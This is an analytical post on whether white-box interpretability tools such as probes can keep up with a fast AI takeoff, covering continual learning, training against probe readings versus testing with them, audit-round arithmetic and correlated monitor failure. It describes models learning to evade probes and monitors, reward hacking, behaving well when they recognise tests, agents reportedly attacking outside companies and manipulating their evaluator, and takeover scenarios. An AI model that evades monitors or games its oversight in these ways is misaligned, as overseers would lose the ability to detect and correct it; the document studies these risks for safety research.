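Byrnes objects that nobody could repeat an experiment on such a system, because even reading the morning newspaper would change it. Frozen copies also partly solve this problem, since developers could save the weights before the system read the newspaper and restore them for each repetition. But the running system would keep changing, so a result from the frozen copy might not hold for it a week later. By the time a two-week audit finished, its findings would describe an outdated version of the system.

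Other tools would take longer to rebuild. Researchers would have to retrain a sparse autoencoder and name its components again, which might take days even with AI agents doing most of the naming. They could recalculate a Jacobian lens automatically, but it produces words only because a language model's output layer ranks words, so it would rank actions if the new system's outputs were actions. Natural language autoencoders depend on the model's own ability to read and write. Adapting them to an unfamiliar design could take weeks or months of research, even if the new system were fluent in English.

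AI might shorten that project. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from a network's weights alone that the network had been trained to play Pong. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra also repaired a small language model by editing 0.016% of its weights, which raised the model's score on a math test from 7.9% to 48.1%. However, these networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra probably learned the skill from training on people's earlier experiments. For a truly new kind of network, no such experiments would exist.

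Refitting a probe can't supply labels for a concept that people don't have. If a system invented something as unfamiliar as linear algebra once was, researchers could still refit a probe on ordinary lies, but their examples would include no lies that depended on the new idea. Byrnes describes a similar problem for supervisors. Suppose an AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A supervisor can't judge one decision in isolation, so checking 0.1% of the decisions takes almost as much work as checking them all. A weaker AI acting as supervisor would have to learn the same new ideas, and its own motives might shift as it did.

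### Reasoning in vectors

A smaller change of architecture could remove the written record of a model's reasoning, even if its weights stayed fixed. In a transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so an early layer can use a late layer's conclusion only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each carries at most about 17 bits. A list of 5,000 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 80,000 bits. A model that fed its last layer's activations back into its first could therefore carry much more detailed intermediate results from one step to the next, without putting them into words.

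In the discussion under *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, one reader suggested this design as a way round the linear algebra problem. The same reader also gave a sceptic's reply, that the new concepts would still be meaningless to a first layer with fixed weights.

If a new kind of AI did not write out its reasoning, black-box monitors that rely on that reasoning would have no text to monitor. Probes and activation-to-text methods would need refitting but could still work, so white-box methods would become more important. They would also be harder to check, because researchers could no longer compare a tool's output with the model's written reasoning. That comparison is imperfect evidence, but it comes from a different source. The leading models of 2026 still write out their reasoning, although Lindsey reports that it is becoming less informative.

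### Would the new concepts be readable?

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has a theory about how the readability of a model's concepts changes with its capability. Evan Hubinger describes it as a curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but cautions that this is his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this theory, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. Concepts become crisp as models approach human level, and beyond that level they stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Olah's evidence that models become easier to read as they approach human level was that the image-recognition network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet.

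Later work suggests that models at the simple end of the curve aren't necessarily easy to read. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety III* (2025) describes experiments by Elhage and colleagues in which even tiny networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

Cammarata's comparison of Qwen3-32B with GPT-2 XL fits the rise towards crisp concepts, although better tools also cleared up some of the earlier confusion. Synthesis AI is more pessimistic about the same range of models and holds that reverse-engineering takes more work as models grow. Both could be right if each concept becomes clearer while the number of concepts grows.

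The end of the curve where models' concepts become alien has the least evidence behind it. Capability isn't a single scale, and models are already superhuman at some tasks while failing at others, so a model might have alien concepts in one field and familiar ones in another. Hubinger suspected that the curve falls at the end only because it is drawn for unaided human readers, and that people with AI assistance might keep up. Byrnes's point about supervisors applies here too, because the assistants would have to learn the alien concepts first, and people would then have to trust their explanations.

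If a single training run took a model from unimpressive to superintelligent, the period when it had crisp, human-like concepts might last only days. A new kind of AI might not follow the same curve at all. Olah and his colleagues found similar features, such as curve detectors, in several image-recognition architectures, which suggests that some concepts appear across different designs. But those networks had all learned to classify pictures, so they were much more alike than a language model and a brain-like system would be.

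### Continual learning in 2026

Researchers use "continual learning" to mean any method that lets a model keep learning after its main training. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence from language models a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with optimism at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei thought the problem was easier than it seemed and Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

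Most work on continual learning doesn't change the model's weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats it as a matter of managing context, the text a model has in front of it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) expects notes and memory files to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. This approach is convenient for white-box methods because tools fitted to a model don't need refitting while its weights stay the same, and people can also read the notes. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), however, a model working from context probably only recombines concepts it already has, whereas learning in the weights could form new ones. No frontier model could do that when the essay appeared.

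Several experiments in 2026 did change the weights. In February the Japanese company Sakana published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small addition to a language model's weights. In October Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a model that alternates between wake and sleep phases. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in short-term components while awake. During sleep it takes no input, moves the information into previously dormant weights, and then trains on examples it generated. It learned to translate a series of new languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones.

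A probe is much easier to maintain on a model that sleeps than on one that never stops learning. The sleeping model's long-term weights change on a schedule, so developers could refit and test their tools after each sleep. Google's design also keeps the architecture fixed and leaves the training rules to people.

A month later, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. It could try out a change up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits, and the best raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times notes that every session began from the original weights, so the model generated changes and selected among them but did not accumulate them. Accumulation is the part of autonomous learning that would matter most in a takeoff.

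### Would a new paradigm arrive gradually?

Progress since 2023 has come mostly from extending language models with more reinforcement learning, better tools and longer memory, and researchers have been able to adapt their methods along the way. Byrnes could fairly reply that steady progress in one paradigm is no evidence against another existing, but this doesn't show that a new paradigm would arrive suddenly.

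Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the best case for a gradual arrival in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt argued that someone would first build a weaker, less efficient version, probably on a large computing cluster, and might combine it with a language model. Developers could also use far more imitation than the brain does, to get useful results earlier. Greenblatt expected a system trained on a much bigger cluster to be able to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt still saw about a 10% chance that, before AI research is fully automated, a sudden advance would equal at least two years of ordinary progress.

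Byrnes thinks any single shortage might delay the weaker versions, but he can't see one that would let a system do impressive work and still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of effort. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency could do this, because early versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and closing that gap would take time.

The experiments of 2026 look more like Greenblatt's account, since they add weak forms of continual learning to language models. Byrnes doesn't accept them as real continual learning, and has said so about Sakana's method. A system that learned everything from its own rewards would be a larger departure than any of these experiments.

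Go shows why it matters whether people build and study the weaker versions of an AI. Earlier Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill, and researchers could have examined each one. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best player to above the best in about 25 hours of a single training run.

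## Should readings of a model's internals be used to train it or only to test it?

A developer who can read signs of dishonesty from a model's activations can use them to train the model or only to test it. Training the model to show fewer of these signs may make it more honest, but it may also remove the signs and leave the dishonesty in place. A reading kept out of training is more likely to stay informative, but it can only give the developer a reason to reject the model. Training a replacement takes time, so a very fast takeoff makes the choice harder.

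Many people in AI safety regard training a model on readings of its internals as a serious mistake. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" and Mowshowitz's name for the practice, "The Most Forbidden Technique". Others think some versions of this training are among the most promising ways to align a model.

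### How training can spoil a reading

The earlier three-number probe flags any score above 0, and it gives a lie with activations (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) a score of 2.0. Suppose developers add this score to the error that gradient descent reduces. The most direct way to lower the score is to move the activations in the direction opposite to the probe's weights, (2, −1, 0.5). Subtracting half of those weights from the activations gives (0.5, 1.0, 0.75), which scores about −0.6. The probe no longer flags the lie, though the model may still output it.

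*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 post, predicts that alignment will look like "training on interp", but accepts that backpropagating through a probe would fail. Gradient descent can shift one direction in the activations far more easily than it can rebuild the circuits behind a complicated behaviour. The post proposes using the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning instead. Gradient descent then makes the rewarded attempts more likely, but gets no information about how to lower the score by changing the activations.

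Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts at a task, and the probe catches 15 of those cheats. If all the honest attempts succeed, 16 of the 17 rewarded attempts are honest, so training mostly teaches honesty. But if the task is too hard to do honestly, the one cheat that the probe missed is the only attempt rewarded, and training strengthens whatever made the probe miss it.

This may help explain a result in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which tested several ways of penalising cheating in a small open model, Qwen3-4B. In a coding task, the model could learn to evade even very accurate monitors, but including easier problems could reduce the cheating. Monitors that gave the model more to learn from were better at suppressing cheating, but the model also evaded them more often. Applying these lessons to medical chat and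 biography writing reduced bad behaviour to 0%, compared with 70–100% with simpler monitors.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but thinks a brain-like system could avoid the most obvious failure. People feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must turn that belief into a reward signal. In his account, the signal changes people's desires but doesn't directly change the beliefs that produced it, so learning can't directly make the reading less accurate. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires this way. Byrnes also warns that the design could fail in less direct ways, as human compassion often does.

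### Goodfire's case for intentional design

Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training and try again. Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, argues in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) for using interpretability to see what each training example would teach a model and to keep only the wanted lessons. For example, a text that solves mathematics problems in pirate slang teaches both the mathematics and the slang. Interpretability tools can split the resulting gradient into labelled parts, and a developer could keep only the mathematics.

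Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model is still trained on text with pirate slang and finds another way to represent it. McGrath says other methods avoid this by "not fighting backprop", meaning they don't work against what the model is learning from the data. He imagines a language model that monitors every update and uses a constitution to decide what the model in training should learn.

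One reply in the forum discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that choosing among the parts is safe only if developers can interpret all of them, because otherwise the training pressure moves to the parts they don't understand. Even Cammarata, who is optimistic about reading neurons, still has a few per cent left to explain. McGrath acknowledges that the meanings of a model's parts also drift during training, so interpretability tools may go out of date. A single run that crossed a capability threshold would be a hard case, because the parts that implemented the new ability might have no labels yet.

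Goodfire's first large test concerned invented facts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, some to detect invented claims and others to assess whether the model had properly corrected or withdrawn them. The second group's scores served as rewards. These probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't improve its reward by changing its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same safeguard to train a model that writes practice tasks for other models.

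The complete system reduced invented claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model inventing less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led it to invent less in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, although Prasad and colleagues checked this in only one training run.

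Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims by searching the web would have cost an estimated $344,000. Such cheap supervision would be valuable in a fast takeoff. But the probes had learned from examples labelled by Gemini, and after a large jump in capabilities there might be no grader able to label the examples that matter. Prasad and colleagues also say that with more training, the model could find it easier to evade the probes than to learn the intended behaviour.

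Goodfire announced another method in November, which Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told the models not to open the file. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalise this. The company says the technique sharply reduces cheating, but has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. It is betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly.

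### Can developers train on one reading and test with another?

Nanda thinks researchers should find out how well training on a model's internals works instead of treating it as forbidden. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (February 2026), he points out that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason why this should be acceptable for a model's outputs but not for its internals.

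One practical argument for using internals only for testing is that developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations. If they train on the activations until the bad signs disappear, they may have no independent check left. Nanda answers that a model's internals can be read in many ways, so activation oracles might still work after probes had failed. McGrath suggests training with tools that need little compute and testing with slower, more thorough ones, but warns that tools based on the same assumptions could fail together.

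Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ran a small test of whether other probes can still detect toxicity after a model is trained using some probes. They trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer less toxic replies to toxic comments, using either a text classifier or probes to choose the better reply in each pair. They then tested two probes not used in this training and two that they fitted afterwards. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a toxic reply above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

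| What chose the better replies | Toxic replies after training | Probes kept out of training | Probes fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| one probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All three methods reduced toxicity from 23%. Unexpectedly, probes worked worst on the model trained with the text classifier, even though that training used no internal readings. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training with probes encourages the model to preserve what the probes detect. They ran each experiment only once, so the differences may be partly noise. But the result suggests that keeping a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate, so developers would have to recheck it after any substantial training.

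They also passed gradients directly through the probe while training the model on toxic comments. This helped little, with 35% of replies toxic instead of 38%. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes still worked well. Nanda is more worried about refitting a probe every hundred steps and continuing to train against it, which could eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

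### What rejecting bad models achieves

A comment under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a way to compare training on a reading with testing on it. Suppose each training run has probability p_a of producing an aligned model, p_c of producing a misaligned model that the test catches, and p_u of producing a misaligned model that the test misses. Suppose also that a company discards every model that fails the test and trains again until one passes.

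Take probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first run produces a misaligned model that passes 10% of the time. In the 40% of cases where the first model fails, the company trains again, which adds another 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. A third run adds 1.6%, and so on. The chance that the company ends up with a misaligned model is therefore

$$p_u + p_c\,p_u + p_c^2\,p_u + \dots = \frac{p_u}{1-p_c} = \frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 17\%$$

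The average number of runs is 1/(1 − p_c), or about 1.7. Without the test, the company would have a misaligned model half the time.

Training on the reading is therefore better than only testing with it if training gets the misaligned share below 17%. If training only halved the share, from 50% to 25%, the company would do better to use the reading as a test and reject the models that failed. This assumes that training on the reading makes it useless as a test, so the company can't also use it to reject models afterward.

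A commenter on the post argued that this is the wrong way to analyse the proposal, because a single model can behave well in some situations and badly in others, and the proposal is about how training changes those tendencies. That objection is fair for a habit such as cheating on tests, but the calculation is more useful for a settled hidden aim, which a model either has or lacks.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives a less hopeful example, in which only 10% of training runs produce an aligned model and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones would pass. Discarding the models that fail raises the aligned share from 10% to 50%, but takes about 5.6 runs for each model that passes. If the developers train on the test instead, and misaligned models can easily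 learn to pass it, the aligned share probably stays near 10%. According to the post, though, discarding failed models can't rescue a very poor training method. If only 1% of runs produce an aligned model, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

### When another run is no better than the last

These figures assume that every run is independent and has the same odds. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, calls this assumption "very unrealistic". Successive runs would probably differ in only a few settings, and even different methods would come from people who share many ideas.

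In an extreme case, the company's method either always produces an aligned model or never does, with even odds, and the test catches 80% of misaligned models. The first model still has a 0.5 chance of being aligned and passing, a 0.4 chance of being misaligned and caught, and a 0.1 chance of being misaligned and passing. If it passes, there is therefore a 17% chance that it is misaligned. But if it fails, the method doesn't work, and any later model that passes must be misaligned too. A company that kept training models until one passed would end up with a misaligned model half the time, the same as if it had never run the test.

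Real cases probably lie between these two. A failure should still make developers less confident in their method, and *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends using failures to learn which methods to abandon. Someone then has to work out what went wrong and find a different approach, which takes more than another run.

In a fast takeoff, repeating the same run may take too long. If each run takes two months, a company whose first two models fail the test loses four months, and with the original probabilities this happens 16% of the time. Its competitors could pass it during that delay. A company with time for only one run may have to use a model that fails the test, so keeping the test informative matters less than improving the odds that the first model is aligned. A fast takeoff therefore makes training on internal readings more attractive, but it also leaves less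 time to find out whether the training worked.

A commenter under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggests a less wasteful form of rejection. Developers would track a measure of cheating during training without using it to reward or penalise the model. If the measure rose, they would stop, find and repair the tasks that allowed the cheating, and restart from a version saved before the rise. They might lose days of training instead of a whole run. Cheating could still go undetected by chance, but the training would not reward the model for hiding it.

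Another proposal, in *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, is to evaluate a version of the model saved before any training on interpretability tools, and to trust the later version no more than that one. This makes sense if the two versions have similar abilities. If the later version is much more capable, good results for the earlier one would be weak evidence about it.

### How much does a passing result prove?

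Both calculations treat p_u as known, but developers can't count the misaligned models that their test misses. Suppose 40% of a company's models fail the test. The true probabilities could be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, as before, or 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The company would see the same failure rate in both cases, but in the second, half of the models that passed would be misaligned.

Nanda raised this kind of difficulty in 2025, when he argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Existing tools miss things and explain only part of what a model does. Some of its behaviour may come from a long tail of odd special cases, and researchers lack the ground truth to measure how much they have understood. Signs of deception can show that a model is misaligned, but finding none proves little, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough. Nanda also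 thinks that a sufficiently capable model's internals might mislead its auditors.

Nanda's main complaint was that people judge the two approaches by uneven standards. They reject behavioural tests because a deceptive model could behave well when watched, and conclude that the only reliable approach is to look inside, without asking whether that has equally serious problems. Nanda had once accepted this argument himself. He came to think that, without major breakthroughs, neither approach would make superintelligence safe with high reliability, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He was less sure what large numbers of automated researchers might achieve.

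He still held this view in February 2026, when he wrote "We don't have lie detectors that I trust" and said it was unsettled whether interpretability is useful as a test. These doubts also weaken the case against training on internal readings, because spoiling a test matters less if the test doesn't work well.

A probe can miss information that is present in a model, so a negative result may mean little. In research this year, one team found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, but Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained probes that worked very well in the same setting. Comparisons with black-box methods are mixed. Probes have matched or beaten them on several tasks, but in another study white-box tools didn't make an AI agent better at alignment audits.

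Nanda concluded that interpretability is worth keeping as one layer of defence among several. Probes take so little compute that they can run all the time, and they can pass suspicious cases to a check that takes more, such as another model that reads the written reasoning. A second layer helps most if it fails on different models from the first. In the original example, the test misses one in five misaligned models. Adding a second test with the same miss rate, but independent errors, would cut the misaligned share of passing models from 17% to about 4%. If both tests miss the same models, the share stays at 17%.

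A company must also be willing to act on a bad result. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings of a model's internals may not persuade people to take strong and expensive action, although they can help explain why something the model did was dangerous. In a fast takeoff, a company that discards a model could lose its lead, and a probe score alone might not convince its managers to take that risk.

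## How does the speed of takeoff change the evidence that is available?

Managers deciding whether a probe score justified discarding a model would want to know how well the probe had worked before. Researchers could offer four kinds of evidence. The probe might agree with ground truth, for example by identifying models in which researchers had planted a hidden goal. The same recipe for building the probe might have worked on a series of earlier models. The probe might have helped explain a real incident after it happened. And people outside the company might have repeated the tests and got the same results. All four kinds take time to collect, and a shorter takeoff would reduce some much more than others.

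### What happens to each kind of evidence

A fast takeoff affects ground truth less than it affects other kinds of evidence. Planting a hidden goal takes only some extra training, so researchers could probably do it to a new model within days and see whether a refitted probe finds the goal. But some ground truth takes months to get. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out in an essay on giving AIs safe motivations that developers may want to train or test a model on tasks that take many months. Suppose researchers want a probe that detects a model quietly sabotaging a six-month research project. They can't check whether the probe is right until someone has worked out why the project failed, and a two-month takeoff would be over by then.

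A method's record of success on earlier models depends on how many of them researchers examine. The hypothetical laboratory that produces a new model every two days would produce thirty in two months, but two-week audits done one after another would cover only four. Its staff could cover more by running audits in parallel, but then no audit could use lessons from others still under way.

Incidents take longer to become evidence, because someone has to notice that something went wrong and then find out why. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026) describes an episode involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of AI agents reportedly went beyond their tasks, launched cyber activities against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that assessed their performance. A critic commenting under *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post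 by Paul Christiano, who has gone back to lead the Alignment Research Center, complains that developers supervise their models so badly that they took several weeks to notice some of them hacking outside companies. If the two-day laboratory took three weeks to notice an incident, it would be ten models further on by then, and its investigators would be explaining the behaviour of a model about one-sixth as capable as the current one.

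Outside replication is the slowest. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic this year to estimate how fast its research was moving, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence because it might have helped competitors, so readers of the report can't check the central estimate. The company has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes such arrangements but writes that the companies aren't giving full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

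Outsiders who wanted to repeat a white-box result on a company's own model would need the model's weights or activations, which are among the things the company most wants to keep secret. They can study open models instead, many of which are Chinese. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That delay is tolerable if takeoff lasts five years, but in a two-month takeoff outsiders would still be studying models from before it began.

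### Do alignment problems appear first in weaker systems?

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that in a slow takeoff, many aspects of the alignment problem will already have caused trouble in systems too weak to be catastrophic, so companies will do a lot of work on them for ordinary commercial reasons. Much of this evidence would come from that trouble and the work it prompts. In a fast takeoff, he argues, the danger never looks much more obvious beforehand than it did in 2022, so people who were already worried do most of the research.

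A slow takeoff gives developers more chances to test probes in real use, as with Google's probes for cyber-misuse. Google had a commercial reason to build them, users test them every day, and a missed case is usually survivable. A probe for hidden long-term goals can't be tested this way unless weaker models develop such goals and are caught. In a fast takeoff, that might not happen, and the first naturally occurring example could be a dangerous model.

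Shlegeris admitted that he kept picturing a fast takeoff even after the arguments had mostly persuaded him of a slow one. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that takeoff will be slow. Models too weak to take over have already blackmailed people in tests and attacked real companies, so the years up to 2026 look like his slow case, but progress could still speed up sharply. If it did, developers would keep the evidence they already had but gather little more about models between today's and the dangerous ones.

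Christiano doubts that more examples of failure would help much. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack Hugging Face to get a reward and one that tries to take over the American government. Watching present methods fail might therefore not inspire better ones, so he would rather develop alternatives in advance. This is a good argument about where to look for new ideas. But even if stronger models misbehave in familiar ways, developers need a record of how a particular probe performs on those models to know whether it will catch them.

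The post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy. It argues that a month during takeoff is more useful for safety research than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems. One reader estimated that it is ten times as useful for alignment research. If this is roughly right, a fast takeoff removes the most useful months, and years of earlier preparation may not make up for them.

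### How many rounds of checking fit in?

A simple model shows how quickly the opportunities disappear. Let G be the gap in capability between today's model, which developers can check safely, and the first dangerous one. Let g be the progress made in a year, and let τ be the length of an audit in years. If developers finish one audit before starting the next, the number of rounds that fit into the gap is

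$$N = \frac{G}{g\,\tau}$$

Capability can be measured by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. If the gap is two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) and an audit takes a month, developers have time for 24 rounds of auditing when effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, but only 2 when it grows by 12 a year, or tenfold every month. The two-day laboratory would be slightly faster than this if its scale measured effective compute, since a 237-fold gain in two months is about 14 orders of magnitude a year.

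How much should someone trust a tool after it has passed every round? An old formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough answer. It assumes that every round has the same chance of failure, that nobody knows what that chance is, and that all values from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the first test. After N successes and no failures, the estimated chance of failure next time is

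$$\frac{1}{N+2}$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 24 successes, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1 in 26, or about 4%. After 2 successes, it is 1 in 4, or 25%.

The result depends as much on the length of the audit as on the speed of progress. Companies seldom publish how long their white-box audits take, so one month is only a guess. METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic was of a different kind, but it gives some idea of how long careful outside work can take. The table counts only completed rounds.

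| Length of audit | 1 order of magnitude a year | 2 a year | 12 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| two weeks | 52 rounds, 2% risk | 26 rounds, 4% | 4 rounds, 17% |
| one month | 24 rounds, 4% | 12 rounds, 7% | 2 rounds, 25% |
| 11 weeks | 9 rounds, 9% | 4 rounds, 17% | 0 rounds, 50% |

The middle column may be closest to the present. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the historical rate was about one order of magnitude a year, the rate is now about two, and an 11-week audit would fit into the gap only four times. At 12 orders of magnitude a year, the dangerous model would arrive before the first audit finished, so the 50% in that cell is just the rule's default when nothing has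 been tested.

A steady g is a simplification. In a self-accelerating takeoff, progress would be slowest at the beginning, so most of the rounds would take place early, on the weakest models, leaving the fewest checks in the last stretch before the dangerous model. But AI systems might also shorten the audits, which would allow more rounds.

### What the extra rounds are good for

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a round covers much more progress in the fast case. With monthly audits, effective compute grows by about 21% between rounds in the slow case and tenfold in the fast one. A fair comparison uses the chance that the tool keeps working through another hundredfold growth. In the slow case it would have to pass 24 more rounds, and by the rule the chance of that is 25/49, or about 51%. In the fast case it would have to pass 2 more, and the chance is 3/5, or 60%.

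A long run of monthly successes doesn't make the tool any more likely to keep working through the next hundredfold growth in effective compute. The fast case's small advantage is an artifact of the rule's starting assumption. The slow takeoff is safer because developers would discover a failure before effective compute had grown by more than about a fifth, and they could repair the tool while they still had a recent model on which it had worked. In the fast case, the model might already have ten times the effective compute of the last one they understood.

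A jump removes this advantage however long the preparation lasted. Suppose 24 monthly audits go well and a single training run then produces a model with 100 times the effective compute. The rule still gives a 4% chance of failure, because it depends only on the number of rounds, not their size. But success on small steps is weak evidence about a much larger one. If the jump is as risky as 24 ordinary steps together, the chance of failure is about 49%. Even this may be too low, since a jump could bring an ability that none of the smaller steps produced.

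The count of successful rounds, N, can also be wrong without a jump. Researchers can confirm that a round succeeded only if they know the right answer, and a model that recognises tests can make a failing method look successful. Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have counted as a perfect round if nobody had questioned the result. For a tool that looks for hidden goals, N should therefore include only rounds in which researchers had planted a goal or independently confirmed one, which may be far fewer than the number of models they examined.

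### Safe tests and dangerous situations

More rounds would not solve a problem that Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers central at any speed. Developers who rely on a model's good motives will at some point give it an option that could lead to catastrophe and trust it to refuse. They can't test this directly, because a failed test would itself be the catastrophe. They therefore have to test the model where failure is survivable and infer from the results how it will behave where failure is not.

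Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 safe tests. Laplace's rule gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it misbehaves in the next safe test, but the rule doesn't apply to the first dangerous situation, because a model that had been waiting for a chance to cause harm would then have one. Similarly, researchers can measure how often a probe detects lies in safe conversations, but they have to assume that lying looks similar inside the model when the stakes are high.

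People do sometimes get such things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example, and he is also confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had the chance. The moon landing's engineers understood rockets and orbits in detail, so they could predict a flight that nobody had made. Interpretability could in principle provide this kind of understanding of AI. More modestly, it could show whether a model is behaving well only because it believes it is being tested. Carlsmith thinks that ruling out such deliberate deception would make the rest of the problem much easier, because the model wouldn't be trying to hide its remaining failures.

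A fast takeoff makes the problem worse by leaving developers fewer safe tests. As models become more capable, developers can safely test them in fewer situations, unless they restrict what the models can do. A very persuasive model might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and a very good hacker might be dangerous to run on most computer systems. In a gradual takeoff, developers would notice that fewer tests were safe and could improve their containment. After a sudden jump in capability, many tests might already be unsafe. This also affects white-box tools, because refitting a probe or reading activations requires running the model.

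If the first step into dangerous situations goes well, that is some evidence that the whole approach works, and the developers may get useful help from the model they have made safe. But each later, stronger model brings new dangers, and failure remains just as irreversible. If a new model arrived every two days, a company could face several such steps in a week, before it had learned much from the first.

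### Could the methods all fail at the same point?

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The estimate doesn't cover other disasters, which he thinks could also happen if developers fail to apply methods that would have worked.

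He expects monitoring to stop working once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out. By then, they might depend on AI advisers and be unable to tell a real warning from a false alarm. Nobody knows when this would happen, and he thinks the breaking points of different methods are highly correlated. Methods that try to shape a model's goals could also fail together if very capable models learn to aim for whatever is rewarded in training, regardless of how developers set up the training.

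Agreement among several tools is much stronger evidence if their failures are independent. Suppose a company has four tools, each with 24 successes and no failures, and so an estimated 1 in 26 chance of failing on the next model. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 1 in 457,000. If they all depend on the same condition, such as people being able to check the labels, the chance is still 1 in 26. The record would be the same in both cases, because tools that depend on the same condition all work until it fails.

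Christiano makes an exception for the most ambitious interpretability research, which seeks explanations reliable enough to train against. He groups it with his own organisation's attempt to explain mechanically how a network works, which he thinks is considerably more likely to succeed. Less ambitious work on a model's internals belongs with the methods that might fail. White-box tools can therefore provide independent evidence only if they don't rely on the same human judgement as black-box checks. A probe fitted to labels from human reviewers relies on that judgement, but one fitted to goals that researchers planted depends on it less.

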